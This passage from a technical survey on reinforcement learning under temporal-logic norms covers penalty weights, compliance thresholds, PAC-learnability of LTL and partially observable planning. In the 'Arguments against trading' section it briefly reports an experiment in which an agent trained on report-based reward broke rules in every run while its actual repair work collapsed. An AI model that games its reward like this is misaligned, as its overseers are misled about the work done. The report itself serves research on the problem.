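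One test used a game in which a merchant collects wood and ore and sells them at a market. The most important norm was to reach the market before sunset, and the second was to stay out of areas with bandits. The only way to the market led through one such area. The trained merchant crossed it but then avoided a second one, even though the path through it had more to collect.

The algorithm set the punishment at 15.5 for missing sunset and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area, so the more important norm had the smaller weight. This is probably because the merchant already earns money at the market and needs little extra incentive to go there. The punishments therefore depend on what the agent could gain by breaking each norm as well as on how much the norm matters to the user, so they are hard to guess. Even for two norms on this small map, computing them took about two and a half hours and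 up to 256 GB of memory.

The theorem concerns the discounted number of violations, not the probability of a violation. With a discount factor of 0.99, two violations 100 steps from now together count for 0.73, while one violation now counts for 1, so an agent that is optimal in this sense may choose the two later violations over the immediate one.

### What to do after a violation

A formula such as "always not hazard" stays false once the agent has broken it, so a reward for satisfying the formula gives the agent no reason to avoid further hazards. Suppose one such rule covers a courier's working day of ten trips. The short route has an independent 20 per cent chance of a hazard on each trip, and the courier notices when it crosses one. After a crossing on the first trip, it has lost the weight $w$ but can take the short route nine more times at no further loss, gaining 36. The long route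 is better on the first trip only if $0.2(w-36)>4$, so $w$ must exceed 56 instead of 20. Shen's penalty works in the same way, since the agent loses 1 whether it breaks the rules once or many times in a run.

Adding instructions to the formula doesn't help. A user could write

$$\mathbf{G}\,\neg\textit{hazard}\;\wedge\;\mathbf{G}(\textit{hazard}\to\mathbf{X}\,\textit{report}),$$

which means "never enter the hazard, and if you do, report it at the next step". After a crossing, the whole formula is false whether or not the courier reports it. A shield has nothing to offer here either, because it only contains instructions for staying out of the violated state.

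Logicians call a duty that applies only after a violation a contrary-to-duty obligation. Normative restraining bolts can express such duties because each norm has its own formula and its own punishment. The courier would lose one amount of reward for crossing the hazard and another for not reporting it. In the 2025 version, the automaton also resets after each violation, so the agent is punished again for the next one. With a punishment above 20 for each crossing, the courier would take the long route on all ten trips, even after a violation.

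Neufeld and colleagues tested this by requiring the merchant to hand over its goods if bandits attacked it. They forced it to move towards the market so that it couldn't stay at home. The merchant gave up its goods in the first dangerous area and avoided the second. In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026), the agent plays the video game Pac-Man. It must not eat ghosts, and if it eats one, it must stand still for a turn. A conflicting norm, to eat a ghost early in the game, made the first violation hard to avoid. With the better of two learning algorithms, the agent ate about 1.1 ghosts per game but failed to pause only 0.003 times per game.

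### A constraint that stays outside the reward

Makarova and Abbas (2025) separate the agent's mission from its norms in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* ("deontic" means "concerning duty"). A home-care robot might earn reward for finishing its tasks quickly, while social norms require that breakfast usually follow the shower and that medication follow breakfast except on fasting days. They argue that a designer can easily reward speed, but will probably make mistakes when expressing the right balance of duties and exceptions as numbers.

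Their norms include a minimum probability, as in "with probability at least 0.85, avoid the hazard until you reach the goal". They concede that such a threshold can look arbitrary, but point out that engineers often derive it from component failure rates and from what is acceptable in a given use. The algorithm starts with a policy that meets the constraint. It then goes through the states one by one, considers only actions that keep the satisfaction probability at or above the threshold, and switches to the one with the highest value among these if that improves the policy.

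Makarova and Abbas prove that their algorithm returns a local optimum, meaning no valid change of a single action improves the policy. They tested it on two models, with four and six states. On the larger one, it got stuck in a policy worse than the best one. Random exploration helped, but for the harder of two formulas it found the best policy in at most 42 of 100 runs. They also consider only policies without random choices, so with a threshold of 0.9 their courier would have to take the long route every time.

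The proof also has a gap. It relies on every update preserving the constraint, but the published algorithm checks each action only from the state where the agent takes it. Suppose the compliance threshold is 0.9, and the courier must first go down a street where 10 per cent of trips meet a hazard, then choose between a safe road and a better-paid road with another 10 per cent risk. With the safe road, the whole trip complies with probability 0.9, which meets the threshold. The risky road also complies with probability 0.9 when measured from the junction, so the algorithm accepts it, but the whole trip then complies with probability $0.9\times0.9=0.81$. A correct version would have to recompute the probability from the start of the trip after each change.

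### Arguments for trading

Conflicts between norms are a good reason to allow some trade-offs. When Neufeld and colleagues gave the merchant only the norm against dangerous areas, it circled near its home until time ran out. With both norms it had to break one, so no method that insists on perfect compliance has a solution. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, give each norm a weight and have the agent minimise the weighted total of violations. But an agent can trade norms against one another this way and still rank task reward below all of them.

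The second argument is that zero risk is often impossible. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler give the example of a self-driving car whose most important norm is to avoid collisions. Every trip has some risk of a collision, so under strict priority the car never leaves the garage. This objection is strongest against rules that only forbid things. The courier's formula also requires a delivery, so a courier that stayed at the depot would be certain to violate it. Under strict priority, the courier would therefore go out and take the safest route, but it would accept any delay to reduce the risk even slightly.

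To remedy this, they use a weaker ranking. They score each policy by its normalised task reward plus its compliance with each norm, weighted by $b$ for norms of the lowest rank, $b^2$ for the next rank, and so on. A very large $b$ amounts to strict priority. With a smaller $b$, a large improvement on a minor norm can outweigh a slight decline on a major one. They then search for punishments that produce a high score, since computing the convex hull would be infeasible in Pac-Man. In a test where the major norm was to eat a ghost early and the minor norm was to spare one kind of ghost, raising $b$ barely improved compliance with the major norm and greatly reduced compliance with the minor one.

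The Pac-Man results also show why a designer can't simply make every punishment very large. This would have worked with a single norm against eating ghosts. Eating a ghost earns 200 points, and the search produced a punishment of 1,637. As the punishment rose, violations and the score both fell and then levelled off, with ghosts eaten per game dropping from 3.7 to 0.009 and the score from 1,490 to 869. But when the agent also had a conflicting norm to eat a ghost early, too high a punishment for eating ghosts led it to break that norm more often. With the same punishments, violations also depended on the learning algorithm, and the agent broke the more important norm in 4 per cent of games with one algorithm and 41 per cent with the other.

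Emergencies are a third reason. *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* (2025) uses penalties to study agents that have to break a rule to reach an important goal, as people sometimes do. If a courier is carrying blood to a hospital, many people would want it to risk the hazard. A designer can write foreseen cases into the rule as exceptions, but a finite penalty also covers unforeseen ones, provided the reward reflects how important the delivery is.

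Unlike a threshold, a compliance weight can also discourage violations that gain very little reward. Suppose the short route earned 6.1 instead of 10. A courier with a threshold of 0.9 would still take it half the time, using up its whole allowance of violations for an average gain of 0.05. With a compliance weight of only 1, the courier would always take the long route, because the short one would be worth 6.9 and the long one 7. A designer could combine the two methods by setting a minimum satisfaction probability and adding a small penalty for the violations it still allows.

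### Arguments against trading

The first reason to refuse to trade compliance for reward is that the extra reward may not represent any real work. In one of Shen's tasks, the agent had to repair software and publish test reports, and the reward came from the reports. Training on this reward raised the number of attempts with a violation from 1 of 48 to all 48. The score rose almost to its maximum, but the share of repair work that the agent actually completed fell from 0.926 to 0.208, even when it had full authorisation.

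Even when the reward is real, a fixed weight prevents violations only until the agent finds a more profitable one. A weight of 30 keeps the courier on the long route when the short one earns 10. If the courier learns to use the short route better and earns 13 there, the short route is worth 37 in total and the long route 36, so the courier starts to break the rule even though the designer changed neither the rule nor the weight. Under a threshold of 0.9, the same courier would earn more but break the rule no more often than before.

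The reward and the harm may also fall on different people. The delivery company collects the 4 extra units, while the people near the hazard bear the risk. A weighted sum offsets their risk with the company's gain, as if the gain compensated those people. If the company also sets the weight, it decides how much their safety is worth.

These objections are to trading violations for task reward, so they still allow the tolerance that the garage example calls for. A threshold can permit some violations without letting the agent trade them for reward, and a ranking can settle conflicts between norms before task reward is considered. The argument from unavoidable risk therefore supports tolerating some violations more than it supports trading them for reward. Emergencies are harder to handle this way because the agent needs to weigh the task's purpose against the rule, and neither a fixed threshold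 nor a strict ranking that puts the task last lets it do so.

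## Whether compliance can be guaranteed by learning from samples

Once a designer has decided how heavily to penalize violations, or has forbidden them, the agent still has to find a policy that complies. A planner with the correct model of a fully observed environment can compute a policy with the highest possible satisfaction probability for any LTL formula. If some states are hidden, parts of this problem become undecidable. A learner can only sample the environment, so it can at best offer a guarantee that probably holds after enough samples.

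The PAC guarantee from the first section takes this form when the value of a policy is its satisfaction probability:

$$\Pr_{\text{samples}}\Big(\Pr(\hat\pi\models\varphi)\;\ge\;\max_{\pi}\Pr(\pi\models\varphi)-\epsilon\Big)\;\ge\;1-\delta.$$

Here $\hat\pi$ is the learned policy. The outer probability is over the randomness in training, and the inner ones are over the randomness when the agent is in use. As before, $\epsilon$ is the error tolerance, $\delta$ is the failure probability, and the required number of samples must not depend on the unknown transition probabilities. Algorithms with such a guarantee exist for discounted rewards but cannot exist for most LTL formulas.

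### One failure in a million steps

Suppose a robot has to stay in a safe area forever, written $\mathbf{G}\,\textit{safe}$. At each step it holds its position with one of two brakes, but it doesn't know which is which. One brake never fails. With the other, the robot has a one-in-a-million chance at each step of rolling out of the area, and it can't get back. The robot satisfies the formula with probability 1 if it always uses the good brake and probability 0 if it always uses the bad one, because even a rare failure happens eventually.

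The probability that the bad brake doesn't fail in 10,000 trials is $0.999999^{10{,}000}\approx0.99$, so the learner will usually have seen nothing that distinguishes the brakes and will have to guess. A robot that keeps alternating between the brakes is certain to fail eventually, and one that picks a brake by coin toss at the start and keeps using it succeeds half the time. For any policy, the satisfaction probabilities in the two environments add up to at most 1, so no policy is close to optimal in both.

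More trials would help, but the learner can't know how many it needs. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, show that for pairs of environments like this one, with failure probability $p$, any PAC learner needs at least

$$N\ge\frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}$$

samples. With $\delta=0.05$ and $p$ at one in a million, this is 2.3 million. If $p$ is one in a billion, it is 2.3 billion. The learner has to settle on $N$ without knowing $p$, and for every $N$ there is some $p$ small enough to defeat it.

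Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017), in *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL*, had already used an example of this kind to argue that LTL is "simply too unforgiving" for learning. They trace the problem to the sensitivity of LTL formulas to small errors in the model. With discounted rewards, a policy that is optimal in a slightly wrong model is nearly optimal in the real environment, so a learner can plan with approximate transition probabilities. With "always safe", a model in which the bad brake's failure probability is 0 is off by only one millionth, yet a policy with satisfaction probability 1 in that model may have satisfaction probability 0 in the real environment.

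This matters for planners too, because a formal proof about a model can show that a robot is certain to comply forever when the robot is actually certain to break the rule, even if every number in the model is correct to within a millionth.

### Which formulas can be learned

Yang and colleagues prove that an LTL formula is PAC-learnable in every environment if and only if it is finitary. A formula is finitary if there is a fixed number of steps $H$ after which every run has either satisfied or violated it for good.

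| Formula | What settles it | PAC-learnable |
|---|---|---|
| $\textit{safe}\wedge\mathbf{X}\,\textit{safe}$ (safe for two steps) | the first two steps | yes |
| $\mathbf{F}\,\textit{delivered}$ | a delivery proves it, but no finite wait refutes it | no |
| $\mathbf{G}\,\neg\textit{hazard}$ | a hazard refutes it, but no finite period proves it | no |
| $\mathbf{G}\,\neg\textit{hazard}\wedge\mathbf{F}\,\textit{delivered}$ | a hazard refutes it, but no finite period proves it | no |
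| $\mathbf{G}\,\mathbf{F}\,\textit{gate}$ (keep returning to the gate) | no finite period settles it | no |

For the negative half of the theorem, they show that every non-finitary formula has a repeating sequence whose verdict can be reversed at any point. For example, a robot that keeps visiting the gate satisfies the last formula in the table, but at any moment it could enter a corridor from which it never returns. They then build two environments in which the agent goes round such a sequence. In each round, one action has a small probability $p$ of taking the agent to a place where it will satisfy the formula, and the other has the same probability of taking it to a place where it will violate the formula. The two environments differ only in which action does which. The agent can't tell them apart until it has left the loop at least once.

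The result holds even for a learner that can sample any action in any state without first having to reach it, so a better exploration strategy would not change the result.

Yang and colleagues also ran several published algorithms on the formula "eventually reach the goal" in an environment of this kind, using 10 to 100,000 samples and values of $p$ from 0.001 to 0.1. The probability of learning a near-optimal policy rose from 0 to 1 as the number of samples grew, but smaller values of $p$ required more samples. Someone who doesn't know $p$ therefore can't tell from the number of samples whether the learned policy is likely to be near-optimal.

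Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) independently proved in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* that no PAC algorithm exists for safety formulas such as "always safe". Their proof rules out any bound on the number of samples that does not depend on the transition probabilities, however fast the bound grows with the number of states or the required precision.

### What discounting changes

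A designer might convert the formula into a discounted reward, because discounted rewards are PAC-learnable. Suppose the robot earns 0.01 for each safe step and the discount factor is 0.99, so staying safe forever gives a return of 1. With the bad brake, the expected return is about 0.9999. A learner with a tolerance of 0.01 can therefore choose either brake and still meet its PAC guarantee, even though the bad brake is certain to lead to a violation.

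With a discount factor of 0.999999 and a reward of one millionth per step, the bad brake has a value of only 0.5, so avoiding it increases the learner's return. But rewards a million steps away now matter, and the learner again needs millions of samples to identify the bad brake. Discounting makes a guarantee possible because it gives rare, late failures little weight, though they remain just as hard to detect.

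Discounting can also reverse the order of two policies. In the small MDP from the first section, the agent can either gamble on a 50 per cent chance of reaching the goal at once or wait, with a chance $\varepsilon$ of reaching it at each step. Waiting satisfies "eventually goal" with probability 1. If the agent earns 1 on arrival, the discount factor is 0.99 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.001, the gamble is worth 0.495 and waiting only about 0.09. Raising the discount factor to 0.9999 makes waiting better, at 0.91 against 0.5, but if $\varepsilon$ is one in a million, waiting is worth only 0.01 and the gamble is again better.

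Alur and colleagues prove that a better choice of discounted reward can't fix this. For "eventually goal", there are environments where, for every discounted reward machine, some transition probabilities make the wrong policy optimal. The same is true of discounted rewards that depend on the whole history. They also point out that giving a fixed reward at every accepting state, as Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening do to turn a formula into a reward, does not always preserve the optimal policy when the discount factor is below 1.

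Other methods provably make the optimal policy right if the discount factor is close enough to 1. The required discount factor depends on the transition probabilities, so the designer can't calculate it. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, calls existing methods with optimality guarantees impractical for this reason and because they need so many samples.

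### Discounting the logic itself

Littman and colleagues put the discount factor into the meaning of the formula rather than into a reward. In their geometric LTL, each temporal operator has a random deadline, which arrives with some fixed probability at every step. "Always safe" then means "safe until the deadline". If that probability is 0.01, the deadline comes after 100 steps on average, and the robot with the bad brake satisfies the formula with probability 0.9999. Small errors in the estimated failure rate now cause only small errors in the satisfaction probability.

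Alur, Bastani and colleagues (2023) study a version of LTL that gives each run a score between 0 and 1 in *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL*. With a discount factor $\lambda$, "eventually delivered" scores $\lambda^n$ if the first delivery comes at step $n$, and "always not hazard" scores $1-\lambda^m$ if the first hazard comes at step $m$, or 1 if there is none. Two conditions joined by "and" get the lower of their two scores. They show that a PAC algorithm exists for this logic, with no assumptions about the transition probabilities.

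Under the discounted formula, however, a run that breaks the rule can score higher than one that follows it. For the courier's rule with $\lambda=0.99$, a courier that delivers at step 30 and never enters the hazard scores $0.99^{30}\approx0.74$. A courier that delivers at step 10 and enters the hazard at step 200 scores the lower of $0.99^{10}\approx0.90$ and $1-0.99^{200}\approx0.87$, which is 0.87. Even a learner guaranteed to maximize the discounted score would therefore choose the second courier's run over the first.

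This may suit a user who mainly wants early deliveries and late failures. But for a rule that forbids hazards altogether, it brings back the trade-off between compliance and speed that the formula was supposed to exclude.

If different operators have different discount factors, the best policy may need unlimited memory, and it is an open problem whether an algorithm can compute it, even from a known model. If all the factors are equal, a reward machine can express the formula exactly, and finite memory is enough.

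### What a designer would have to know

The impossibility proofs rely on environments with arbitrarily small transition probabilities. If a designer knows that every possible transition has probability at least $p_{\min} > 0$, a PAC guarantee for the original formula becomes possible. In the brake example, if the known minimum is one in a million, then 3 million trials without a failure show with 95 per cent confidence that the brake never fails.

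If any hazard on the courier's short route would appear on at least one trip in five, 14 trips without one give 95 per cent confidence that the route is clear. If a hazard could be as rare as one trip in a thousand, the courier needs about 3,000 such trips. The guarantee holds only if the assumed minimum probability is correct, and the samples can't confirm it, because a transition rarer than the minimum will probably not appear in them. Voloshin and colleagues' exact method for LTL constraints relies on a bound of this kind.

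Shields built from data have this problem too, because no finite number of samples can distinguish an impossible transition from a sufficiently rare one. A designer who knows which transitions are possible from another source, such as the mechanical drawings of the brakes, doesn't need samples to make that distinction.

Jothimurugan and colleagues list other kinds of knowledge that can restore the guarantee, including a bound on the mixing time (roughly, how long the environment takes to settle into its long-run behaviour) and a probabilistic bound on how long runs last. Fu and Topcu (2014) assume that the learner knows which transitions are possible. Yang and colleagues point out that the number of samples Fu and Topcu's method needs also depends on how long the environment takes to reach a steady state. Reinforcement learning is usually meant to work without such information about the real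 environment.

One can also keep the formula, assume less and accept a weaker guarantee. Yang and colleagues describe an algorithm by Ashok and colleagues (2019) for formulas such as "eventually goal". It runs for a set time, then returns a policy and the $\epsilon$ it has established, so the user knows how good the guarantee is. In a bad case, $\epsilon$ is 1, which guarantees nothing.

### Optimal in the limit

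Another way to weaken the guarantee is to drop the limit on the number of samples and require only that the learner eventually succeed. Average reward is a natural choice here because it doesn't discount later rewards. If the robot earns 1 for every step until it leaves the safe area and nothing afterwards, its long-run average is 1 with the good brake and 0 with the bad one. Alur and colleagues prove that rewards of this kind work for all safety and reachability formulas (the latter require the agent to eventually reach some set of states).

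Average reward is harder to use for "visit the gate again and again", because it increases with the frequency of visits, whereas a visit every ten steps and a visit every million steps satisfy the formula equally well. Alur and colleagues show that no reward machine built from the formula alone has the right optimal policies in every environment. In 2021 they left open whether a more elaborate conversion could cover all LTL formulas without knowledge of the transition probabilities.

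Le and colleagues (2024) convert LTL formulas into average rewards on the product of the environment and an automaton. They then solve a series of discounted problems whose discount factors approach 1. According to *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026), this was the first method for LTL whose policies are guaranteed to approach the highest satisfaction probability in the limit, but it came without an implementation or any indication of how fast the policies improve.

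Palasamudram and colleagues claim a stronger result for reachability formulas. Their algorithm doesn't know $p_{\min}$, so it guesses. In stage $k$, it does the following:

1. It sets its guess for the minimum transition probability to $1/2^k$, and uses the same number for the tolerance $\epsilon$ and the failure probability $\delta$.
2. It simulates many runs and estimates the transition probabilities.
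3. It looks for groups of states that the agent can't leave, and accepts a group once it has tried the actions there so often that an exit at least as likely as its guess would probably have appeared.
4. It computes the best policy for the estimated model.

Once the guess is below the true minimum, each stage has a valid PAC guarantee, and the tolerance keeps shrinking from stage to stage. Only finitely many policies choose one fixed action in each state, so there is a gap between the best satisfaction probability and the next best. When the tolerance is smaller than this gap, a near-optimal policy of this kind must be optimal. The failure probabilities of the stages have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail, and from some stage on the algorithm returns only optimal policies.

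The user never finds out which stage that is. If the rarest transition has probability one in a million, the guess is not low enough until stage 20. Before then, the algorithm may accept a group of states as closed when it has an exit. The gap can also be tiny. For an environment with ten states, two actions and transition probabilities in multiples of one tenth, the lower bound on the gap is about $10^{-58}$, and the tolerance doesn't fall below this until stage 193.

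In experiments on nine standard benchmarks, the policies reached their final success rate much earlier, at stage 2 in the median case. On one benchmark, the computed upper and lower bounds on the success probability began to converge only around stage 16. Stopping once the policy looked stable would therefore have worked well in these tests, but it gives no guarantee, because a policy can also look stable when a rare transition has not yet appeared. At least one benchmark was a weak test of the algorithm, because the best possible success probability there was 0 and every policy was optimal.

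They argue that the result extends to all LTL formulas, since earlier work converts these into reachability problems. However, one such conversion, described by Alur and colleagues, adds an artificial goal to the environment and has a parameter whose correct value depends on the unknown transition probabilities. A learner that used it would have to refine this parameter in stages as well.

### Episodes with a fixed end

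None of these difficulties arise if every episode ends after a known number of steps $H$. Any formula about the first $H$ steps is finitary, so the positive half of Yang and colleagues' theorem applies. Jothimurugan and colleagues show that a reward of 1 for satisfying the formula can also be discounted safely if the agent always receives it after step $H$. The reward then arrives at the same time on every run, so the discount factor cannot change how the policies rank.

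The brake example shows why a fixed end helps:

| Length of episode | Duration at one step per second | Probability that the bad brake fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 steps | 17 minutes | 0.1% |
| 100,000 steps | 28 hours | 9.5% |
| 1 million steps | 12 days | 63% |
| 10 million steps | 116 days | 99.995% |

If the robot works for 17 minutes at a time and the user tolerates a loss of 0.01 in satisfaction probability, both brakes are good enough, and the learner doesn't need to tell them apart. If it works for 12 days at a time, the choice matters, but the bad brake fails at least once in three full episodes with probability 0.95. When episodes are finite, a failure too rare to appear in a moderate number of them is also too rare to lower the satisfaction probability much. Over an infinite run, even a very rare failure eventually happens with probability 1, which reduces the satisfaction probability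 to 0.

LTLf alone does not provide this protection, because its sequences are finite but can be any length. Palasamudram and colleagues treat LTLf goals as reachability goals, because the agent succeeds once the goal's automaton reaches an accepting state. If an episode ends only when the courier has delivered, however long that takes, "eventually delivered" is as hard to learn under LTLf as over infinite runs. The designer also has to set a deadline, and a late delivery then counts as a violation.

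The deadline in training must match the deadline in use. A learner trained on 1,000-step episodes can have a valid guarantee for those 1,000 steps and still choose the bad brake, which will probably fail if the robot is left in place for two weeks. DeepLTL's frequent violations in runs ten times as long as those in training suggest that the mismatch matters in practice too.

Even with a fixed end, the theorems cover only environments with finitely many states, and the required number of samples grows with that number. The neural networks in the earlier experiments learned from continuous sensor readings, so the theorems don't apply to them and they have only the empirical kind of guarantee.

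## What hidden states do to guarantees

Hidden states weaken guarantees even for a planner with a perfect model. Many questions about what the agent can achieve become undecidable, and a reward that works for an agent that observes the full state can overstate what an agent with only partial observations can achieve.

### Which questions an algorithm can answer

If an agent observes nothing, its policy is just a list of actions. A program can search for a list that reaches the goal with probability above 0.9 by trying every list, starting with the shortest. It will find such a list if one exists, but otherwise it will run forever. No program can correctly determine, for every POMDP, whether such a list exists. Madani, Hanks and Condon likewise proved in 1999 that no algorithm can compute the maximum expected reward of every POMDP over an unlimited horizon.

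No algorithm can approximate the best list's probability of success in every case either. *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives* (Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol, 2013) cites a proof that no algorithm can always tell whether this probability is at least 0.99 or at most 0.01, even when one of the two is guaranteed to be true.

Other questions remain decidable for some formulas. This table follows the summary by Chatterjee and colleagues. "Yes" means that an algorithm can always answer the question.

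| Formula | Can some policy satisfy it with probability 1? | With probability above 0? | With probability as close to 1 as one likes? | With probability at least 0.9? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\mathbf{G}\,\textit{safe}$ | yes | yes | yes | no |
| $\mathbf{F}\,\textit{goal}$ | yes | yes | no | no |
| $\mathbf{G}\,\mathbf{F}\,\textit{gate}$ | yes | no | no | no |
| $\mathbf{F}\,\mathbf{G}\,\textit{base}$ | no | yes | no | no |

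The last column, which covers compliance thresholds, contains no "yes". Both of the last two rows apply to the courier's original rule, because its automaton can leave "done" only for "violated" and can't return. Visiting "done" again and again is therefore the same as eventually staying there forever. An algorithm can decide whether a courier in any given POMDP can comply with probability 1, and whether it can comply with any probability above 0, but not whether it can comply with probability 0.9.

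A fixed deadline removes the difficulty in principle. If every episode ends after $H$ steps, there are finitely many possible histories, and a program can check every deterministic policy, although the number of policies grows very quickly with $H$. As with learning, using LTLf without a deadline does not remove the difficulty.

### A pump without a light

Hidden states also change how much an agent has to remember. *Probabilistic Automata over Infinite Words* (Baier, Bertrand and Größer, 2009) describes a small automaton that can be adapted into a robot's task. The robot must press a pump's switch again and again. After each press the pump has to recharge, and at each step it finishes recharging with probability 0.5. Pressing the switch too early breaks the pump for good, and the robot can't see when the pump is ready.

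With a light, the robot would satisfy the formula with probability 1. Without one, it has to choose how long to wait. If it always waits 10 steps, each press breaks the pump with probability 1/1,024, so the pump is certain to break eventually. But the robot can wait 10 steps before the first press, 11 before the second, 12 before the third, and so on. The risks then add up to at most 1/512, so the robot keeps the pump working forever with probability at least 0.998. A longer first wait brings that probability closer to 1, but no schedule reaches 1.

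The robot has to count ever longer waits, so it needs unlimited memory. Any controller with finitely many internal states satisfies the specification with probability 0 here, so a designer who searches only among finite-state controllers would conclude that the task is hopeless.

The exact recharging probability also matters. If the agent waits about $2\log_2(i+1)$ steps before press $i$, it has a positive chance of success when the pump finishes recharging with probability 0.5 per step, but no chance when that probability is 0.2. In an MDP with visible states, whether some policy has a positive chance of satisfying a formula depends only on which transitions are possible, not on their probabilities. For POMDPs, Baier and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always decide whether the agent has a positive chance of visiting a given set of states infinitely often. When the states are visible,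 an algorithm can decide this in polynomial time.

### Why probability 1 is easier

For safety, reachability and requirements that something happen infinitely often, whether an agent can comply with probability 1 depends only on the set of states it might be in, as with shields. Chatterjee and colleagues add that the answer stays the same even if the model's transition probabilities are wrong, as long as it is right about which transitions are possible.

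The set of possible states is not always enough, though. In an example from Chatterjee and colleagues, an agent moves among six states that look the same and must eventually stay out of the two bad ones forever. Whatever it does, all six remain possible. A policy based only on this set must therefore always choose action $a$, always choose $b$, or keep mixing them at random, and each of these keeps returning the agent to the bad states. Alternating between $a$ and $b$ works with probability 1, but it requires one bit of memory beyond the set of possible states.

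Their main result is that, if the agent may use only finite memory, it becomes decidable whether the agent can satisfy any given LTL formula with probability 1. They also prove that an agent with $|S|$ states in its product model never needs more than $2^{3d|S|}$ memory states to do this, where $d$ measures the complexity of the acceptance condition. For ten states and $d=2$, this limit is about $10^{18}$. Even with finite memory, it remains undecidable whether the agent can satisfy a formula with probability above a given threshold.

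Whether a controller can meet a threshold becomes decidable if the designer also fixes its number of memory states. *Constrained and Robust Policy Synthesis with Satisfiability-Modulo-Probabilistic-Model-Checking* (2025) uses controllers that make no random choices, and copies every state and observation $n$ times. A policy that reacts only to the current observation in the enlarged model then corresponds to a controller with $n$ memory states in the original. Finding a controller that meets the threshold is NP-complete, so the problem is hard but decidable. The designer still has to choose $n$, and no algorithm can always work out how much memory a task needs.

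If the environment has no probabilities, the agent must satisfy its formula whatever happens. *On-the-fly LTLf Synthesis under Partial Observability* (2026) builds on De Giacomo and Vardi's 2016 general solution to this problem for LTLf. Their construction tracks every automaton state that the unobserved facts allow, so the problem is solvable even when the agent observes only part of the environment.

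### A reward for an agent that can see

Because the exact problem is undecidable, designers approximate it. Bouton, Tumova and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Point-Based Methods for Model Checking in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, turn the search for the highest satisfaction probability into an ordinary reward problem:

1. They build the product of the POMDP and an automaton for the formula.
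2. They ignore the observations and look for groups of states in which an agent that sees its state could stay forever.
3. They mark the states of a group as "success states" if such an agent could satisfy the formula by staying there.
4. They give a reward of 1 for reaching a success state, end the run there, and let the solver SARSOP maximise the expected reward over beliefs.

The agent doesn't have to observe which propositions are true, and step 4 correctly accounts for its uncertainty before it reaches a success state. However, steps 2 and 3 assume that it can observe the full state once it arrives. Bouton and colleagues state as a theorem that the resulting value equals the maximum satisfaction probability, but this holds only if the agent can keep satisfying the formula without observing its state.

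Zhou, Gao and Yu (2026), in *Ensuring Logic in the Fog*, show what can go wrong. In their first example, the agent must visit $s_2$ or $s_3$ again and again. It begins in $s_1$ and can go to one of two pairs of states:

| Pair of states that look alike | What an agent with full sight would do | What the agent can do without seeing its state |
|---|---|---|
| $s_0$ and $s_3$ | alternate between actions $a$ and $c$ | it needs $c$ in $s_0$, but $c$ in $s_3$ leads to a dead end |
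| $s_2$ and $s_5$ | repeat action $a$ | repeat action $a$ |

All four states are success states under Bouton and colleagues' definition, so the planner assigns both pairs the same value, 1. However, no policy can satisfy the formula with probability 1 when the agent is unsure whether it is in $s_0$ or $s_3$, although a policy can do so for the other pair.

The overstatement can be large. Suppose a robot is equally likely to be in either of two identical-looking rooms and has to press a working button again and again. In one room, the right button wrecks the machine, and in the other, the left one does. The planner reports a success probability of 1 because a robot that knew its room would never fail. The real robot can't tell which room it is in, so its first press wrecks the machine half the time, whichever button it chooses, and the true maximum is 0.5.

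The value that Bouton and colleagues compute is still a valid upper limit, because an agent can't do better by seeing less of the state. Their experiments also avoid the problem, because they used formulas about reaching some places and avoiding others, and a rover that has picked up its rock and left has no further decisions to make. On a 4-by-4 grid with rocks of unknown quality, the rover could collect a good rock and exit with probability 0.749. It couldn't do much better because sometimes every rock is bad. Adding the rule "never pick up a bad rock" lowered the probability only to 0.744, since the rover could check rocks with its sensor first. On a larger version with 12,545 states, it satisfied the same combined formula with probability 0.979, and the computation took 87 seconds.

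Planning was harder for a surveillance drone that had to reach a corner undetected, although its model had only 2,402 states. The computation ran out of memory after three and a half hours, before reaching the required precision. The drone could see the ground agent only from nearby, so its belief was usually spread over many possible positions for that agent. The difficulty of a POMDP therefore depends on uncertainty about the state as well as on the number of states.

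SARSOP returns a lower and an upper bound on the value, and in these tests the two were usually within 0.01 of each other. No solver can get the bounds that close in every POMDP, because it could then always distinguish a best probability of 0.99 from one of 0.01, which no algorithm can do.

### A certified lower bound

Zhou and colleagues replace the success states with sets of states. They count a set $\Theta$ as winning if there is one policy, based only on which states are possible, that satisfies the formula with probability 1 from every state in $\Theta$. The reward for a belief $b$ is the largest probability that it gives to any winning set among its possible states:

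$$\hat R(b)=\max_{\Theta}\,b(\Theta).$$

The reward is 1 if all the possible states together form a winning set, and 0 if there is no winning set among them.

In the two rooms, each room is a winning set by itself, but the two together are not, because they need different buttons. The reward is therefore 0.5, which is exactly what the robot can achieve. One of Zhou and colleagues' examples has four possible states. Action $a$ wins from $s_3$ (belief 0.3) and $s_4$ (0.2), action $c$ wins from $s_6$ (0.4), and nothing wins from $s_5$ (0.1). The reward is 0.5, for acting as if the state were $s_3$ or $s_4$. Adding the beliefs for all the states from which some action wins would give 0.9, but no single policy could achieve that.

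The planner is a version of the tree search that Liu and colleagues used. At each belief, it can either switch to the winning policy for one of the sets or keep searching for a better belief. In another example, the agent has a 0.1 probability of being in a winning set. One more action raises this to 0.73, so it is better to keep searching. When the agent switches, its probability of satisfying the specification is at least the reward for its current belief.

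Zhou and colleagues compare the two rewards on a nine-state problem in which the agent must visit certain states again and again and never enter two others. With their reward, the agent ends up in a winning state with probability 0.8 and in a forbidden one with probability 0.2. With Bouton and colleagues' reward, the solver returns a satisfaction probability of 1 and stops planning as soon as the agent reaches the first success state. The resulting policy gives no useful actions after that point and satisfies the formula with probability 0, as does a controller with a single memory state.

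But the bound can be far too low. The pump has no winning set, because every policy that keeps pressing the switch runs some risk. The method would therefore certify a probability of 0, although some policies succeed with probability 0.998.

In larger tests, the method also depended on how well the planner searched. The table shows the satisfaction probabilities that Zhou and colleagues report for a robot on square grids with traps:

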